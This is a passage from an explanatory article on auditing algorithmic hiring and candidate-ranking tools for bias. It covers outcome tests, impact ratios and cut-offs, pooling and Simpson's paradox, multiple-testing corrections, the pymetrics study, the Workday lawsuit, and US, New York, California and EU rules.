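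LinkedIn first looked for ways to close the gap without using gender, then decided to use it. A paired-profile test of the corrected model could therefore find a direct effect of gender that LinkedIn had introduced to make the predictions equally accurate for men and women. A ranker that never receives gender can pass a name-swap test but fail the outcome test if women do better than men with the same recorded profile. A ranker can also pass the outcome test while practicing statistical discrimination, provided the discrimination is accurate. For example, if women reply less often and replies are the outcome, a ranker that scores women lower for that reason will pass.

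*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a few very active users can distort the comparison. In a simulation with 50,000 observations for each of two groups, adding ten people with 1,000 observations each to one group reversed which group the model appeared to favour. Averaging each person's results first solves this problem because everyone then counts equally. Audits of recruiter searches need the same precaution, since one candidate may appear in thousands of searches.

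Predictive parity can also hide errors that cancel out across searches. If a model scores women too low for engineering jobs and too high for human resources jobs, its scores may look accurate overall. Korevaar and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates only within the same search.

### Who can run an outcome test

Platforms can best test rankings against messages and replies, because they log both. Employers know whom they hired and how those people performed, but HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports that most keep performance data and screening recommendations in separate systems. To run a similar test, an employer would have to link the two and keep records of the people it rejected.

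Some organisations have neither kind of record. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies. The agency didn't systematically collect information on what happened after it sent employers a shortlist, and nobody recorded which candidates the search software had left out. Galdón-Clavell could therefore compare selection rates but couldn't run an outcome test.

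Most large audits still measure who gets selected. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and found clear racial disparities in whom the algorithms recommended. Recommendation rates don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

The closest recent example of an outcome-based audit tested interview scores rather than rankings. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real technology jobs in the US and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the applicants' interviews. A year later, they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores predicted who had found work, and at what seniority, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher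 on shortlists based on the AI scores.

Together, these results suggest that the recruiters had undervalued some of the women. But the results do not compare men and women with equal scores, as a full outcome test would, and a tool can predict well overall and still be less accurate for one group. Applicants' later jobs also depended on other employers, who may have discriminated. In addition, many people never completed an interview that could be scored. Recorded interviews, which applicants complete without an interviewer, cut the share who continued by about half, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish one.

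Researchers without outcome data can still test whether a model picks the candidates with better qualifications on paper. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman (2026) constructed sets of résumés in which some candidates were more qualified by design, and found that many language models couldn't consistently pick them. This kind of test doesn't show whether those qualifications lead to better work.

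An outsider could also save a platform's rankings and check the candidates' public profiles a year later, as Avery and colleagues did with their own applicants. But a new job on someone's profile doesn't show whether a recruiter found them through the search. Testing the ranking would still require the platform's records of messages and replies.

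## Judging a finding: pooled data, thresholds and the law

After measuring a gap, an auditor must decide whether it is large enough to matter. In the United States, the usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It helps investigators decide which cases to examine further, but doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The ratio measures the raw gap, without adjusting for qualifications.

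### Why a ranking needs a cut-off

A ranking has no selection rate until the auditor decides which places count as selected. Suppose a search returns 100 men and 100 women in this order:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Top 25 (first page) | 14 | 11 | 0.79 |
| Top 50 | 27 | 23 | 0.85 |
| Top 100 | 53 | 47 | 0.89 |

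The ranking fails the four-fifths rule at 10 and 25 places and passes it at 50 and 100. If one woman replaced one man on the first page, the ratio for that page would rise to 0.92. An auditor who picks the cut-off after seeing these numbers can choose whether the ranking passes.

In real data, the result can also depend on what counts as selection. In the Jobindex searches where recruiters skipped the recommendations, women's ratio was 0.69 for CVs viewed and 0.81 for candidates contacted. The US rule doesn't apply in Denmark, but these searches would fail it if "selected" meant viewed and narrowly pass if it meant contacted.

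Contact is closer to what people usually mean by selection, but it depends on both the ranker and the recruiter. To judge the ranker alone, an auditor could count candidates as selected if they appear on the first page, or within the number of profiles that recruiters typically open. It seems best to name one main cut-off in advance and report results for several others as well.

### Chance and sample size

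The four-fifths rule works badly on short lists. If a large pool has equal numbers of men and women and the software orders them at random, a first page of 25 candidates passes only with 13 of one gender and 12 of the other, so 69 percent of first pages would fail. Even with 100 places, 27 percent of random lists would fail.

Auditors therefore combine the ratio with a test of statistical significance. In a study of one vendor's hiring algorithms, Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was at least 1.96 standard errors. The second condition is the same *z* test that auditors of job ads used to compare audiences.

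Results for small groups often fail the four-fifths rule without being statistically significant. If software recommends 120 of 200 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.72, but *z* is only 1.7. With one fewer Black applicant recommended, the ratio would be 0.67 and *z* would be 2.1, enough to count as adverse impact. An auditor who reports "no adverse impact" for 13 out of 30 should add that the sample was too small to rule it out.

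The number of people needed also depends on how selective the job is. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 80 and 60 percent, an auditor needs about 80 people in each group. For rates of 20 and 15 percent, the auditor needs about 900, although the ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

### How pooling jobs can reverse a result

A platform that fills many jobs can calculate one ratio for all of them or a separate ratio for each. Here is an invented example with two jobs:

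| | Black applicants who passed | White applicants who passed | Ratio of Black to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 15 of 100 (15%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 255 of 500 (51%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 1.59 |

Black applicants do worse than white applicants for each job, but the software appears to favour them when the figures are pooled. This is because most Black applicants applied for job A, where most applicants pass, while most white applicants applied for job B, where most are rejected. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who used only the pooled figures would report adverse impact against white applicants, with a ratio of 0.63.

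Pooling can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single job, much as Berkeley's overall admission rates did for women.

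Testing each job separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, which makes a difference harder to detect. In the example, the difference is clearly significant in job A (*z* = 3.7) but not in job B (*z* = 1.1). The Mantel–Haenszel test compares people only within jobs, then combines the results. In job A, 64 percent of all applicants passed. At that rate, 256 Black applicants would have passed, 16 more than did. The same calculation for job B gives 19, four more than passed. The total shortfall is 20 people. Chance would typically produce a deviation of about 5.5, so the combined result is 3.6 standard deviations from equality.

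For a job-search platform, this means calculating the gap within each search, or at least within each occupation and area, before averaging.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues showed how much pooling can matter. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications.

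Applicants to these jobs played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored 0.5 or higher were recommended, and 58 percent of applicants to the average position met that threshold. The researchers treat the rest as rejected because each position received about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to review them all.

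Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, well above the threshold. The difference between those two rates is dozens of standard errors, so chance can't explain it. But with so many applications, even a small gap can be statistically significant, so significance is little help in judging whether a gap is large.

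When the researchers analysed each position separately, however, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Those positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74 percent of those from Asian applicants, respectively. Grouping positions by occupation would have hidden nearly all of this, because the ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

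These percentages count everyone who applied to the affected positions, including many applicants whom the models recommended. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each affected position, 11,513 more applications would have gone forward. That is about 29 percent of Black applicants' applications to those positions and 7 percent of all their applications in the analysis. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, because the most successful group sometimes did best partly by luck.

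Earlier studies of pymetrics had been more favourable. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), which the company funded, Christo Wilson and colleagues examined its process. Bommasani and colleagues report that the auditors inspected seven models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A later analysis by the company's own researchers found no disparities that would prompt legal scrutiny, but it pooled all applications.

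The 2021 and 2026 findings can both be right. A check during training uses the vendor's test data, while the later study used data from actual applicants. If a model passes narrowly on the test data, a different mix of applicants can push its ratio below 0.8. Seven models are also too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects about one position in ten. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, the chance of missing it would have been almost half.

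Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

The study doesn't adjust for qualifications. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of whether the games predict success at work. They also don't know whom employers hired, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller disparities. So the study shows unequal results for particular jobs, but it doesn't show that the models rejected Black applicants who would have done those jobs as well as the people the models recommended.

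About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, which adds more uncertainty. The researchers expect their totals to be too low because they could not test positions where few applicants reported their race. But applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could raise or lower a position's ratio.

An impact ratio also can't show whether the same people are rejected every time. Among applicants to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the average rejection rate of 42 percent applied independently each time, the figure would be about 3 percent. Among applicants to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, again more than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the large experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which 108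 companies screened applicants in their own ways, and found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

### Testing hundreds of jobs at once

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by chance. If the models treated everyone alike, about 2.5 percent of positions would still show a significant shortfall for a given group. For Black applicants that would be about 19 positions out of 772, and probably more, because the auditor always compares them with the group that did best.

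Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5 percent of flagged positions on average. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises down the list:

limit for the *i*th smallest *p*-value = 0.05 × *i* ÷ number of tests

With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.001 for the second smallest and 0.005 for the tenth smallest. The auditor finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant.

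| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes most of the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants but less than half of that against Black and Asian applicants. It also makes real disparities harder to detect in small positions, so the true share could lie between the figures in the two columns.

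Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on how the auditor chose the job. Someone who complains about one particular job has run one test, while someone who scans 800 jobs and complains about the worst has run 800. Tests can add up quickly in ranking audits. An audit that compares five groups at four cut-offs in 50 searches runs 1,000 tests, and about 50 of them would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance even if there were no bias.

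### Where qualifications enter US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, courts have applied it to disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group, whatever the employer intended. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department that is critical of the doctrine, describes the three steps of a case:

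1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Qualifications mainly enter at step 2. In the invented search used earlier to explain adjustment, women's impact ratio was 0.73, but men and women with the same experience had the same chance of reaching the first page. In court, a plaintiff could begin with the 0.73 ratio. The employer would then have to show that long experience improves job performance enough to justify favouring it. An auditor who adjusts for experience and reports only that the gap is zero has decided step 2 in the employer's favour without any evidence about the job.

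In step 1, plaintiffs must show a low ratio and identify the specific practice that caused it. The Supreme Court held this in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), in which workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the lower-status jobs and white workers most of the better ones. In a ranker, the practice could be the retrieval stage, the prediction of replies or the weight given to recent edits. A platform can find out which by switching off one component at a time and recalculating the ratio. Outsiders usually can't, but Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated.

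Reranking experiments are also useful at step 3. Suppose a platform stops ranking candidates by years of experience and only checks whether they have the three years the ad requires. If women's ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.90 and the people hired do equally well, the audit has found a less discriminatory alternative.

Reordering candidates by race or sex to reach the 0.8 threshold is legally riskier than changing how the software uses experience or predicted replies. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. Re-ranking by gender, as LinkedIn once did, could face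 a similar objection. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change to the software is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

None of this applies when a paired-profile test finds a direct effect of race or sex. Such an effect is evidence of unequal treatment, and an employer can't excuse it by showing that the overall ratio is above 0.8.

### Federal policy and the Workday case

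Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281 was issued in 2025 to limit it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigations based on the doctrine, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes.

In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and that disparities should count only when they point to likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would be presumed to be job-related. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and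 produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. National Law Review notes that cost and ease of administration would factor into whether an alternative is "equally effective."

If courts accepted this reading, a raw impact ratio would carry little weight, and nearly any ranking input with a plausible connection to the job would survive a legal challenge. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact liability under Title VII.

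The EEOC may rescind the Guidelines. Its plans for the coming year included doing so, according to National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules. But in June the government renewed its approval of the record-keeping that the Guidelines require, through June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but the statute would remain, and an auditor could still calculate the ratio.

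Private lawsuits continue, including one that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, adds that Mobley blames the software for blocking him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

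In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, a position the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

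That ruling lets the claims proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates. The case matters to auditors because the defendant is a vendor that serves many employers, so the two sides could get very different ratios from the same records, depending on whether they pool applicants across employers or compare them within each job. A long series of rejections doesn't show that age, race or disability caused them, so evidence of how the software treated comparable applicants would be much more informative.

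### New York, California and the European Union

Unlike Title VII, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The ratios aren't adjusted for qualifications, and the law sets no minimum. A reader who sees a ratio of 0.70 can't tell whether the tool is biased, the applicants differ or the requirement is justified.

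The law's implementing rules also set a cut-off that suits rankings poorly. For a tool that gives scores, they define the selection rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. In the search with 100 men and 100 women, the top 100 score above the median, and women's ratio there is 0.89. The published audit would look fine, even though the ratio is 0.79 on the first page and 0.67 in the top ten. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example of an audit appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which would produce the same kind of pooled figures that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

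Few employers seem to publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. In December 2025, auditors for the state comptroller reported at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city agency responsible had reviewed the same companies and found one case.

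Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case involving an automated hiring system. The state doesn't require a particular ratio, but the regulations mention the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An old audit of a different version of the software would therefore do little to help an employer, and a recent audit could hurt the employer's case if it found a problem that the employer ignored.

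The European Union's AI Act classifies software that targets job ads, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues say its requirements for providers and users of such systems begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. It requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to manage risks, so an audit would have to explain how a disparity arises and what the provider did about it, not only report a ratio.

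### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can't judge a ratio without knowing how the auditor produced it. An audit report should include at least the following:

- The event that counts as selection and the main cut-off, with a statement of when the auditor chose them and the results at other cut-offs.
- The number of people selected and not selected in each group, for each job or search. Readers can then recalculate the ratios and check for pooling errors.
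- Whether the figures count people or applications. Stanford HAI's summary gives the 26 percent in the pymetrics study as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 31 percent.
- How the auditor determined each person's group, and how many people have no label.
- The ratio, the difference in percentage points and a margin of error for each.
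- The number of tests, including those with unremarkable results, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- The raw gap beside every adjusted gap, with the evidence that each qualification matters to the job.
- The version of the software, the dates, and whether the data came from real applicants or a test set.
- Who paid for the audit, who chose which models or jobs to examine, and whether the platform could block publication. The agreement between Bommasani and colleagues and pymetrics gave the company no right to edit or veto their research.

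For job A in the pooling example, the main result would read: "The software passed 240 of 400 Black applicants (60 percent) and 80 of 100 white applicants (80 percent). The impact ratio is 0.75, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.85. We have not adjusted for qualifications." The interval excludes 1, the ratio for equal pass rates, but includes values above and below 0.8. For job B, the ratio is also 0.75, but the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.24, so the data are compatible with a severe disparity against Black applicants or a moderate one in their favour.
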